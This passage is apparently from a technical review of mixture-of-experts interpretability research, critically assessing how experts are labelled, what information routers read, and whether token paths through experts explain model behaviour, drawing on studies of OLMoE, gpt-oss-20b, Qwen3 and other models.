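The team also checked whether they could predict an expert's effect on new text from its label. They chose ten random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE and used Gemini to write 20 test prompts per expert from its label alone. Each prompt had a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. For the role-playing expert, one prompt was "The boss has a high resistance to physical", with "damage" as the target.

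Direct logit attribution estimates how much each expert's output raised the target's score. When all 64 experts in the layer were ranked by this measure, the expected expert usually came first or elsewhere in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts in the same layer, it went unselected 80% of the time.

OLMoE's routing makes these results less striking. For each token, the model runs eight of the 64 experts in a layer and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any selected expert with a positive contribution is in the top eight. On average, an expert is also not selected for 87.5% of tokens. If the team checked routing at the trigger word, as the set-up implies, an expert would be absent from about 80% of the control prompts by chance. The informative finding is that experts were consistently selected on prompts written from their own labels, and were sometimes the largest contributor.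 The team calls the attribution causal, but did not test this by switching any expert off.

A bigger limitation is that each label and its test depend on the 40 snippets where the expert's contribution peaked. An OLMoE expert receives about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens on average. A high F1 shows that these peaks have something in common, but it provides little information about what the expert does on its other tokens.

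One of the team's failed labels suggests what the rest might contain. The explainer labelled expert 5 in layer 11 of OLMoE as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 snippets contained "i.e.". But the expert also helped complete "Answers" and "jungle", file paths beginning with "C:", and a web address. The label's F1 was 0.46. The team attributes this to the explainer relying too heavily on the most frequent example, but another possible explanation is that the expert has several functions.

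### Collections of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues propose that an expert normally specialises in several things. Text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, the categories sharing an expert are mostly unrelated, whereas a domain specialist would handle related ones, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, for example, one expert's description covers words for bruises and other injuries, code and mathematical notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

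A linear router can easily send tokens about unrelated topics to the same expert. If the expert's row of the router matrix is roughly the sum of a direction for injuries and a direction for diodes, either feature alone raises the expert's logit.

Lasy's team gives two reasons why training might favour this. One is interference, the same consideration that leads networks to put features in superposition. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference, whereas features for anatomy and disease often appear in the same passage and would interfere. This argument omits a benefit of grouping related features. If they need similar processing, one expert could learn it once for all of them.

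The other reason is load balancing. A small training batch may contain only a few subjects, but the balancing loss pushes the router to use all the experts, so text on a single subject has to be spread across them. Xi Wang and colleagues derive a related result in a simplified model where every token's vector is a shared part $\mu$ plus an individual part. A router that nearly minimises the balancing loss must give $\mu$ almost the same effect on every expert's logit, so $\mu$ barely affects which experts are chosen. In a batch of medical text, the direction for "medical" would be part of $\mu$. They also cite a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues, in which models balanced over small batches lost their topic specialisation. It is unclear how far this applies to OLMoE, whose training batches contained 4 million tokens, enough for a wide range of subjects.

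### Counting clusters

To test the hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted each expert's selection. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most. The team then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's features occupied. A single-domain expert should occupy one. If the features were assigned at random to equally large clusters, the expected number would be

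$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE-1B-7B. Experts therefore seem to have some thematic coherence, but much less than if each specialised in a single domain.

However, a real domain specialist might score well above 1, because a broad domain like programming could easily occupy several of the 50 clusters, with comments in one and import statements in another. The chance figure of 16.6 is also too high if the clusters differ in size. If five clusters held half the features, for example, the expected number would be 13.4. Shuffling the actual features among experts would give a better estimate of chance.

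The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert, even though OLMoE selects eight experts for every token. When several experts respond to the same group of related features, the method splits the group among them, which could make each expert look more varied than it is. The cluster counts are good evidence that experts do not each specialise in one narrow topic, but they do not measure how unrelated an expert's features are.

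### Explaining an expert feature by feature

RouterInterp, the method that gives the paper its name, turns these collections into descriptions in three stages. It begins by identifying the features that help an expert get selected. Let $s_i$ be the expert's router logit and $\tau_i$ the $k$-th highest logit among all the other experts. The expert runs when the margin

$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i$$

is positive. With the logits 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0 and two active experts, expert 2 has a margin of 0.1 and expert 3 a margin of −0.1. For each feature $j$ with activation $f_j$ and direction $d_j$, the method estimates the contribution to the margin as $f_j\,(d_j \cdot \nabla_x m_i)$, or roughly how much the margin would fall if the feature were removed. It then ranks features by their average positive contribution when the expert runs, minus the same average when it does not, and keeps the top 45.

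The next stage collects passages where each feature is active and splits them into two sets, according to whether the router selects the expert. In the last stage, Claude Sonnet 5 reads both sets for all 45 features and writes one description, merging only the features that follow the same pattern.

Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then used the description to judge 100 passages per expert, 15 of which contained tokens that the router had sent to the expert. The average F1 was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. The Hamburg method, which the team ran with its original prompt, scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where 19% of its labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

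RouterInterp's descriptions can be several sentences long, while the Hamburg prompt allows at most 12 words, so part of the gap may come from length. One of the team's controls also allowed long descriptions, but based them on whole passages from an expert's traffic, without grouping by feature. It scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, which suggests that the features add about 0.07 or 0.08 to the score. Even with the features, the descriptions are far from a full account of when an expert runs.

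### Why 0.8 and 0.3 can describe the same method

The Hamburg team reports F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts, but Lasy's team measured an average of 0.31 on OLMoE with the same labelling method. Much of this difference comes from the tests, because F1 depends heavily on the proportion of positive examples. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, always answering "active" gives an F1 of 0.67, as always answering "noun" did on the previous section's balanced sample. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, always answering "active" gives a precision of only 0.15 and an F1 of 0.26.

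Suppose a scorer using a label accepts 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. On the balanced test, the label's F1 is 0.80. On the unbalanced test, the scorer accepts 12 of the 15 positives but also 17 negatives, so F1 drops to 0.55 although the label is just as good.

The tests also use different positive examples. The Hamburg positives come from the expert's 40 strongest snippets, whereas Lasy's include any passage with a token routed to the expert. Lasy's scorer is also stricter, rejecting passages that merely share a word or a topic with the description. All three differences lower the second set of scores, so the two papers' scores cannot be compared. Lasy's own comparison is fair in that every method was tested the same way, but the test favours descriptions of everything an expert receives, which the Hamburg labels were not meant to provide.

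### Do a few experts serve every subject?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Illusion of Specialization* that models send most of their computation to a small group of experts, whatever the subject. They ran OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. In each layer, they looked for experts that ranked in the top $k$ in at least eight of the nine domains. From these, they selected those with the best combinations of high and stable rank as the layer's "Standing Committee".

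The committees the researchers highlight had two to five members and received up to 70.5% of the router's total weight. The sets of top experts for any two domains overlapped by about 87% on average (the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one). Words such as "what", "suppose" and "the" tended to go to committee members in several domains, while technical terms were spread over many experts. The researchers conclude that the committee handles reasoning and syntax, while the other experts handle specialist knowledge.

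But by default, the study records the router's output only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same few words. If these prompts did too, the study compared the nine domains at nearly identical tokens. That would explain both the high overlap and how four of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 64 experts could take 70% of the routing weight in a layer, which load balancing is supposed to prevent over ordinary text.

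The study's measure of concentration supports the same conclusion. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 when a few receive all of it. If every question used the same $k$ experts equally, the coefficient would be $1 - k/N$, or 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for Qwen3. The reported averages are 0.896, 0.921 and 0.947, close to what top-k routing would produce for a single repeated token. Qwen3's higher value, which the team links to its larger pool of experts, follows from its lower $k/N$.

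Committee membership was not very stable either. When the team reduced OLMoE's $k$ from 8 to 6, only 39% of the original members remained.

The team also suppressed the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. These experts mattered for answering, but they also had the highest weights, and the team acknowledges that it did not systematically compare them with random or equally active experts. The study establishes at most that questions on different subjects share experts just before the model answers.

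Xi Wang and colleagues found something similar in gpt-oss-20b. While the model was reading, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts in its late layers. The patterns diverged once the model began to generate its answer. The overlap weakened without the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message, and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B showed no comparable overlap. Xi Wang and colleagues suspect that the late layers were already preparing the standard opening of gpt-oss-20b's responses.

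### What a linear router guarantees

The central claim of *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* is that specialisation comes from how a model arranges its hidden states, the vectors that routers read. For a router matrix $W_r$ and two hidden states $x$ and $x'$,

$$\lVert W_r x - W_r x' \rVert \le \lVert W_r \rVert\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

so two tokens with close hidden states must have close router logits. The paper proves a tighter version that counts mainly the differences along the directions in which real hidden states vary most. Its measurements on five models agree with this.

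The abstract describes similar hidden states as "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but the proof supports only sufficiency. OLMoE's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions and its router has 64 rows, so a hidden state can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without affecting any logit. The paper's plots also show tokens with very different hidden states but similar logits, as stated in the main text. Sufficiency also holds more for logits than for expert selection, because a small change in the logits can reverse the order of two experts near the cutoff.

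The result is compatible with superposed specialisation because unrelated hidden states can share experts. It also explains why domains such as mathematics and news articles tend to use different experts, since their hidden states tend to differ. The argument does not require hidden states to be organised in ways that people would recognise.

One experiment shows that human categories can be a misleading guide to what experts specialise in. Researchers ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as one model's solutions to different problems. The choice of experts evidently depended about as much on which model wrote the text as on which problem it solved. Every text was mathematics, though, so the experiment does not test whether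 experts distinguish mathematics from other subjects.

### Which of these answers conflict?

The findings about neurons do not conflict with superposed specialisation. An expert could have one neuron that responds only to injuries and another that responds only to diodes, and the router would still send it two unrelated kinds of text. Lasy and colleagues make this point about the toy-model experiments, which measured overlap inside experts but did not examine why the router chooses an expert.

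An expert can also receive varied inputs and still have a narrow effect on the output. Expert 17 in OLMoE's layer 15 receives a broad mix of tokens and mostly promotes closing braces. Lasy's team clustered features by the text that activates them, which doesn't show whether an expert does the same thing to all its inputs. An expert that handles both injuries and diodes might apply a similar transformation to them, or it might contain separate mechanisms for each. The team raises this question but does not test it.

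The real disagreement is over whether an expert can be treated as a single unit with a single role, as *The Expert Strikes Back* recommends. Across all the tokens routed to an expert, the evidence favours Lasy's team. On OLMoE, the Hamburg labels barely score better than always answering "active", even allowing for a strict scorer. But that test counts every routed token equally, including those on which the expert adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If the few tokens with the largest outputs accounted for most of an expert's total output, a label based on them could still describe most of what the expert contributes.

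One could measure this by adding up $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$ over all the tokens an expert receives and finding what share of the total comes from tokens that fit its label. Neither team reports this share. Without it, a label such as "role-playing games" is a reasonable guide to where an expert has its strongest effects, but a poor basis for assuming that removing the expert would affect only games.

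## What information does the router read when it chooses experts?

Anyone with a model's weights can calculate exactly which directions in the residual stream its routers can use. Working out what those directions mean is much harder. Most of the evidence correlates expert choices with some property of the text. It suggests that routers in early layers depend heavily on the token itself, while routers in middle layers depend more on what the token means in context and less on its language. The evidence that routers use part of speech and position is weaker.

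### What a linear router can see

The router logits depend only on the part of the stream vector $x$ that lies in the row space of the router matrix $W_r$ (the set of all weighted sums of its rows), so $x$ can change in many directions without changing any logit.

Ye and colleagues use this to split $x$ in two. They apply singular value decomposition, which factors the router matrix as

$$W_r = U \Sigma V^\top$$

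The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the row space, and there are at most as many of them as there are experts. Projecting $x$ onto these directions gives the router-visible part, and the remainder is the router-blind part:

$$x_{\text{vis}} = VV^\top x, \qquad x_{\text{blind}} = x - x_{\text{vis}}$$

Since $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix, $W_r x_{\text{blind}} = U\Sigma V^\top x - U\Sigma V^\top V V^\top x = 0$. The blind part adds nothing to any router logit, whatever it encodes, but the selected experts still receive both parts of $x$.

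Suppose the stream has three dimensions and there are two experts, with router rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The rows are perpendicular, so scaling them to length 1 gives the columns of $V$. For $x$ = (3, 1, 2), the visible part is (2, 2, 2), the blind part is (1, −1, 0), and the logits are 4 and 2. The vector (0, 4, 2) has the same visible part and therefore the same logits. The logits depend on the first two entries only through their sum.

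Some changes to $x$ that alter the logits don't affect the choice either. Adding (0.5, 0.5, 1) to $x$, for example, raises both logits by 1 but leaves their order and the gate weights unchanged. So with $N$ experts, at most $N-1$ directions affect the routing. Kimi K3's router is an exception because it uses a sigmoid and a correction bias, so an equal shift in the logits can change the order of its experts.

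Models normalise the stream just before the router by dividing it by its root-mean-square size, so $x$ must be the vector after this step for the algebra to hold. A large blind part increases the divisor and shrinks every logit by the same factor. Unless the router adds a bias, the experts keep the same ranking, but their gate weights become more even.

### What the two parts predict

Ye's team ran six models on about 2 million tokens of web text and trained probes to predict which expert would have the highest logit. Probes given the visible part were right about 99% of the time for the current layer but only about 35% for the next one. Probes given the blind part were right about 67% of the time for the current layer and 65% to 75% for the next.

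The 99% follows almost directly from the algebra, since the probe only has to learn the router's own weights. The 67% is possible even though the blind part has no effect on the current logits, because the same components write to both parts. Suppose an attention head adds (2, 0, 0) to the stream whenever the text is in French. In the example above, (1, 1, 0) of this is visible and (1, −1, 0) is blind. A probe could detect French from the blind part alone and predict the expert that French text usually gets, even though deleting the blind part would leave every logit unchanged. Ye and colleagues therefore call any relationship between the blind part and current routing correlative.

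The next router has its own matrix and reads different directions, so much of what it will use is in the current router's blind part. The team concludes that the control signal rotates from layer to layer, and that experts transform the blind content into the next control signal. The probe results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one in which the information was already in the residual stream and no expert had to transform it.

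A comparison of adjacent layers is similarly ambiguous. The blind parts in neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.75 to 0.90 (1 means the same direction), while the visible parts were much less alike. But the visible part would change even if the stream did not. If the next router in the example read only the direction (1, −1, 0), its visible part of the same $x$ would be (1, −1, 0), at right angles to the old one, (2, 2, 2). The comparison is good evidence that successive routers read different directions, but not that the model rewrites the information itself.

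A random guess among 32 to 128 experts would be right only 1% to 3% of the time, so Ye's team goes too far in describing the 35% as almost no information about the next layer. Some of the gap between the visible and blind parts may also reflect their size, since the blind part has 15 times as many dimensions as the visible part in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 89 times as many in gpt-oss-20b.

### A few large dimensions

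Routers tend to put their largest weights on the dimensions of the stream that have the largest values, with an average correlation of about 0.6 across layers and models. To test how well these dimensions predict routing, the team gave a probe only the 2% with the largest average magnitude.

| Model | Stream dimensions | Experts per layer | Maximum visible share | Top expert predicted from 2% of dimensions |
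|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 1.1% | 57–78% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% | 50–60% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% | 48–57% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 6.3% | 47–61% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 1,536 | 62 | 4.0% | 37–72% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 128 | 3.1% | 31–41% |

The ranges cover every fourth layer. The paper's main text gives 38% to 78%, but several layers of GLM-4.5-Air fall below that. Random sets of dimensions of the same size predicted the top expert only 1% to 6% of the time, so the large dimensions contain a lot of information about routing. In OLMoE, about 40 of the large dimensions predicted the top expert roughly half the time.

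Ye and colleagues call these dimensions causally sufficient to drive the choice. A probe can't establish that, for the same reason that the blind part's 67% doesn't show an influence on routing. The large dimensions may be correlated with other things the router reads. A more convincing test would set the other 98% of dimensions to zero and check how often the model's own router still picked the same experts. The probes also predicted only the top expert, whereas most of these models run six or eight.

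### Tracing the scores back to earlier layers

The part of the residual stream visible to the router is a sum of what earlier components wrote, so each router logit is also a sum. *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to break each logit into contributions from the token embedding and from every earlier attention and mixture-of-experts layer. It can then split the attention layers into heads and the mixture-of-experts layers into individual experts.

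Suppose three components produced the $x$ = (3, 1, 2) of the earlier example:

| Component | Written to the stream | Score for expert 1 | Score for expert 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention layer | (1, −1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Earlier expert | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total | (3, 1, 2) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The attention layer favours expert 2, and the other two components favour expert 1. Li's team measures a component's influence by the variance of its scores across the experts. A component that gave every expert the same score would have zero variance, and removing its scores would not change the ranking.

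The method needs one approximation. Normalisation divides the whole stream by a number that depends on all the components, and the method divides each component by that same number. The contributions then add up exactly, but each differs slightly from the effect of removing that component, because removing it would change the divisor.

The team applied the method to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, using the first 32 tokens of web documents. The token embedding's direct influence on routing was strong in the first two mixture-of-experts layers and then fell rapidly. After the first few layers, earlier experts usually influenced routing more than attention did. In OLMoE, attention's strongest effect was that of the first attention layer on the first router.

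Some experts influenced routing many layers later. In OLMoE, expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 (counting layers from 0) had especially strong effects, which peaked around layer 6 and again near layer 10. In Qwen3, one expert in layer 2 had the strongest influence on routing in nearly all later layers. Several of these experts were already known for their extremely large outputs, but large outputs don't guarantee a strong influence on routing. One such expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite ranked only 55th in its layer for influence on the next router.

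Li and colleagues also tested whether variance predicts changes in routing. For each of the 64 experts in OLMoE's layer 1, they removed its direct scores at three later routers and measured how far the selected experts moved in the ranking. Expert 9 had by far the largest effect. Across the 64 experts, the rank correlation between variance and movement was 0.58 to 0.71, depending on the layer. Variance is a useful but imperfect guide, perhaps partly because a component can reorder experts that had no chance of selection.

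Adding up direct contributions can also hide indirect ones. When the team set the output of expert 9 in layer 1 to zero, the unusual influence of layer 4 also disappeared. They infer that expert 9 triggers expert 14 in layer 4, and that the two must act together. The decomposition attributes the scores to layer 4, even though they depend on an expert in layer 1.

A more basic limitation is that the variance measures a component's influence on the router, which can be large even if the component carries no information about the token. The variance compares scores across experts for one token at a time. If a component wrote (5, 5, 0) to the stream for every token, its scores would be 10 and 0 and its variance would be 25, far above anything in the table, but it would only add a fixed bias towards expert 1. Load balancing discourages a large overall bias of this kind, but individual components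 could still have one if others cancelled it.

This might explain how a few experts can influence routers throughout the network even though, according to Ye and colleagues, the visible part at one layer poorly predicts the next layer's choices. Directions shared by many routers could contain mostly constant contributions, with the token-specific information in directions that differ between layers. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a test would only require measuring how much each component's scores vary across tokens.

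### From directions to properties

Ye's team also probed the two parts of the stream for language, token identity and position. The blind part contained more information about each in every layer of all six models. The difference was largest in the middle layers and smaller at the beginning and end. From this, the team argues that routing bypasses such surface features through most of the network.

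The unequal sizes are a problem here too, because a part with 1,984 dimensions will usually reveal more about anything than one with 64. A fairer comparison would use random 64-dimensional slices of the stream, but the paper does not report one. The change across layers is more informative because the number of dimensions in each part stays the same.

A router can also read a property to a greater or lesser degree. In OLMoE, a random direction has on average 3% of its squared length in the part visible to the router, so almost any feature will move the logits slightly. It matters more whether the feature moves them enough to change which experts run. Lasy and colleagues come close to testing this when they rank features by their contribution to an expert's selection. Most studies of language, grammar and position instead look for statistical links between the property and either the experts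 chosen or the stream.

### Meaning

The best evidence that routers respond to meaning comes from Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025). *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* tested six models, including DeepSeek-R1, which has about 670 billion parameters. One experiment used a thousand pairs of sentences that shared a word. The word had the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, as when someone carries camping gear and sound carries over water. If routers depended on the token alone, the word's sense would not affect which experts they chose.

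To compare models with different numbers of experts, the team corrected for chance. If two selections of $k$ experts share $o$ of them, the score is

$$\frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

The score is 0 when two selections overlap as much as expected from random selection, and 1 when they are identical. DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256 routed experts, so two random selections share 0.25 experts on average. Two selections that share six experts have a score of 0.74.

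In all six models, the overlap was higher when the sense was the same. The difference was largest in the middle layers and generally grew with model size, although Llama-4-Scout showed a strong effect for its size. The results are statistically clear, but the effect is small. The axis for the average differences is marked only up to 0.06, which for DeepSeek-R1 would be about half an expert out of eight.

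The other experiment kept the sentence fixed and changed the word. For example, the team replaced "glorious" in a remark about a show with "splendid" or "notable". The closer synonym shared more experts with the original word, again in all six models.

Each experiment rules out an explanation that the other leaves open. The first compares uses of the same word, so word identity cannot explain its result, but the surrounding sentences may have been more alike when the senses matched. The second keeps the context the same, but close synonyms may also resemble each other in frequency or style. Sensitivity to meaning explains both results more simply than two separate confounds do.

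The set-up may also have increased the effect. Olson and colleagues asked each model to define the word in its sentence, and started the reply with a stock phrase that ended in the word. If they recorded the routing at that last word, the model was about to write a definition, which would differ with the word's sense. The routers may have been responding partly to this upcoming definition, and that influence might matter less when the model reads ordinary text.

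A router could also choose experts by the kind of question a sentence asks. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) constructs a one-layer model in which attention separates a sentence's template from its subject. The router uses the template to pick an expert, and the expert looks up the answer for the subject. For example, all sentences of the form "the capital of X is" could go to the same expert, whatever country X is. The paper constructs the weights mathematically instead of training them, so we don't yet know whether trained models learn this solution.

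### Language

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared how four models route translations of the same text. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over all tokens and measured how far the result diverged from that of the English version. They averaged because tokens rarely match one to one between languages.

Routing for non-English text differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers and least in the middle layers. This pattern was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It was less consistent in OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, but still appeared for French and Chinese. Mathematical and medical text showed a weaker, opposite pattern, with routing that differed most from that for general text in the middle layers.

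This agrees well with evidence from Ye's probes that language becomes less visible to routers in the middle layers. But neither study separates language from token identity near the ends of the network. French and English text contain different tokens, so routers that read only token identity would also send the two languages to different experts.

Models also performed better in languages that they routed more like English. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between divergence from English routing and reading comprehension scores was between −0.80 and −0.95. In gpt-oss-20b it was weaker, between −0.40 and −0.60. For Bambara, which the models barely understood, divergence stayed high throughout. More training data in a language could improve both comprehension and routing, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one affects the other.

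Bandarkar and colleagues therefore intervened on the routers. They identified experts that each model used more often for English mathematics than for general text, then favoured those experts in the middle layers on maths problems in ten other languages. They raised the experts' logits by half a standard deviation in two models and forced the experts to run in gpt-oss-20b.

| Model | Maths accuracy in other languages, before → after | Change in English |
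|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% → 71.5% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% → 78.0% | −0.4 points |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% → 58.9% | −2.4 points |

Gains on medical questions were smaller, between 0.7 and 1.0 points. Extending the intervention slightly beyond the middle layers hurt performance. The team tuned the selection threshold and the strength of the intervention for each model, so some of these small gains may come from that tuning.

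The gains suggest that routers sometimes fail to select useful experts when a problem isn't in English, so even in the middle layers their choices depend on something that varies with language. That could be the language itself, or it could be how strongly the stream signals the topic. If a model understands Bengali less well, the stream may contain a weaker signal that a Bengali problem is about mathematics.

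The team also found no expert that specialised in both non-English text and one of the two subjects, and took this as striking evidence that models separate language from task. But strict thresholds make such a result more likely. In Qwen3, only 22 of the 3,584 experts in the target layers qualified for the mathematics intervention, and two sets that small could easily share no experts by chance.

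### Part of speech

In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) recorded which experts processed each token in every layer of six models. They trained a small neural network to predict the token's part of speech from this record alone. Accuracy ranged from 75% for OLMoE to 89% for Phi-3.5-MoE. Some experts also handled a large share of one category. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the 16 experts accounted for 85% of the punctuation tokens, compared with the study's uniform baseline of 12.5%.

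But always guessing each word's most common part of speech was right 91% of the time, without routing information. Antoine and colleagues note that their network had a harder task, because it was not given the word. It might still have been able to identify the word from the experts chosen for it. The study split the data by token, so the same word could appear in both the training and test sets. If "the" usually followed similar paths, the network could learn that those paths indicated a determiner, even if no router used grammatical information.

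In three of the models, removing the records from the first layers reduced accuracy more than removing those from the last. This fits the same explanation, since early routers depend most on the token. A better check would use training and test sets with no words in common. Testing on words such as "drink", which can be a noun or a verb, would be better still.

Li and colleagues also found that the scores from token embeddings clustered by part of speech, especially for function words. But a token has the same embedding in every context, so the embedding of "drink" produces the same scores whether the word is a noun or a verb. The clusters therefore show that words of the same class tend to affect routing similarly, but not that the router uses a word's role in the sentence.

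### Position

The main evidence that routers use position is that position information is available to them. In *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025) trained classifiers on the vectors entering OLMoE's first mixture-of-experts layer and found that these vectors evidently encode rough position. The classifiers correctly identified which half of a 256-token sequence a token was in 91.7% of the time. They could not distinguish odd positions from even ones (49.9%), and they identified the exact position only 3.6% of the time, against 0.4% by chance.

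The paper argues that if a classifier of similar complexity can extract position, the router can too. But the classifier was trained to extract position and could use all 2,048 dimensions, while the router can use at most 64 directions, which were learned for other reasons. The classifier would be just as accurate if all the positional information lay in directions the router cannot read.

Bershatsky and Oseledets also found that nearby tokens used the same experts more often than they would if experts were selected at random. Nearby tokens usually share a topic and often belong to the same phrase, so this would happen even if routing did not depend on position.

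The first token is a clearer case, because its scores differed so much from those of later tokens that Li and colleagues analysed it separately. They suspect that attention detects its position, leading to unusually large expert outputs that then alter the normalisation and the scores. They did not test this explanation, and an effect confined to the first token would be little evidence that routers distinguish the tenth token from the hundredth.

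## Does a token's path through many experts explain more than any one expert?

A token's path usually tells us much more about what kind of token it is than any one of its experts does. It is less clear that paths explain what the model does with the token. In the most direct test so far, forcing tokens onto a chosen path changed the format of a model's text but barely changed its subject.

### Why a path can be more specific than an expert

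In each layer, gpt-oss-20b runs 4 of 32 experts, which allows 35,960 sets per layer and about 1.3 billion combinations across two layers. Most studies of paths keep only the top-1 expert in each layer, the one with the highest logit, but nine layers still allow $32^9$ paths, or about 35 trillion.

A path can be specific to one kind of word even if every expert on it handles unrelated kinds. Suppose one expert receives words for injuries and diodes, and an expert in the next layer receives words for injuries and spices. Only the words for injuries pass through both. Lasy and colleagues, who found that single experts mix unrelated features, suggest that sets or paths of experts may be easier to interpret.

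The second layer only helps if it groups tokens differently from the first. Real layers overlap a good deal, so paths are much less varied than multiplying the number of experts in each layer suggests. According to *Semantic Parallelism* (2025), the experts chosen in five layers of Mixtral-8x7B predict the next layer's choice with about 70% confidence. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues studied a model with 24 layers of 16 experts. After they renumbered the experts to align neighbouring layers as closely as possible, a token's top expert stayed the same from one layer to the next 62% of the time.

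### Tokens that share a path

Ye and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish web text. They recorded each token's top-1 expert in layers 8 to 16, where surface features such as language are least visible to the router, and grouped tokens whose experts matched in all nine layers. They report thousands of coherent groups. If tokens were spread evenly over the 35 trillion possible paths, chance would produce only one or two matching pairs.

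Many of the groups shown in the paper contain words from more than one language. One contains "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, 海外 and 境外. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish "grasa" (fat) and the Chinese term for blood lipids, and a third contains Adidas, McDonald and the Chinese name of Lenovo.

These examples are striking, but the paper gives no coherence score for the exact-path groups and does not report how many of the 10 million tokens belong to such a group. It also doesn't score single experts and paths in the same way, so it has no common measure for its contrast between polysemantic experts and monosemantic paths.

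The paper's numbers come from a related experiment that grouped tokens by cluster instead of by exact path. In each of the nine layers, the team sorted tokens into 32 clusters using only the router-visible part of the stream, then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in every layer. They repeated this with the router-blind part and with the whole vector. They sampled 100 groups of each kind, discarded the roughly 5% that an automated rater found uninterpretable, and counted the distinct tokens among ten samples from each remaining group. Groups averaged 4.3 distinct tokens for the visible part, 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole vector.

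Ye's team describes the visible clusters as more monosemantic, but at least 95% of all three kinds passed the rater's check. A blind cluster usually contained a single token repeated ten times, which is about as coherent as a cluster can be. The visible clusters instead brought together different words with related meanings, which supports the idea that routers group tokens by something more abstract than their spelling. However, as in the team's probing experiments, the visible part is far smaller than the blind part, and any small slice of the stream might not preserve the exact token.

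### Three uses of the colon

Ye and colleagues also plotted 500 paths of the token ":" through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The colon marked a type in Python code (as in `a: int`), introduced a list, or separated hours from minutes. These three uses formed visibly different bundles of paths.

The plot can't show whether the routers responded to the colon's function or to the text around it. Type annotations appear in code and clock times follow digits, so routers that only distinguished code, prose and numbers might produce the same bundles. Testing clock times inside Python code would help separate the two explanations.

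The colon is also a weak example of why a path is needed. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) identified the most common expert for each of the colon's three uses, and the three uses had different experts in 26 of the 32 layers compared. A single layer might therefore be enough to tell these colons apart. The path would matter more for distinguishing them from all the other tokens routed to the same experts.

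Gu and colleagues show individual paths through the experts that mostly handle punctuation, people's names, or verbs of speech such as "said" and "explained". Avinash's *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) counted how often OLMoE-1B-7B used each expert on 80 prompts. A linear classifier using these counts identified with 92.5% accuracy whether a prompt concerned code, mathematics, a story or a factual question. But this result concerns overall expert use. The counts pool all of a prompt's tokens and don't record which experts each token passed through from layer to layer, so two prompts with very different token paths could have identical counts.

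### Forcing tokens onto a path

Athmaram and colleagues tested whether paths affect what a model does. To build a path for religion, they ran words such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith" through Qwen3-30B-A3B and recorded the top-1 expert for each word in every layer. The most common top-1 expert in each layer became that layer's target. They then added 8 to the target expert's logit in each of layers 16 to 31 while the model generated text. This put the target among the eight selected experts, and the router chose the other seven as usual. For comparison, they gave the same boost to a path made of one random expert per layer.

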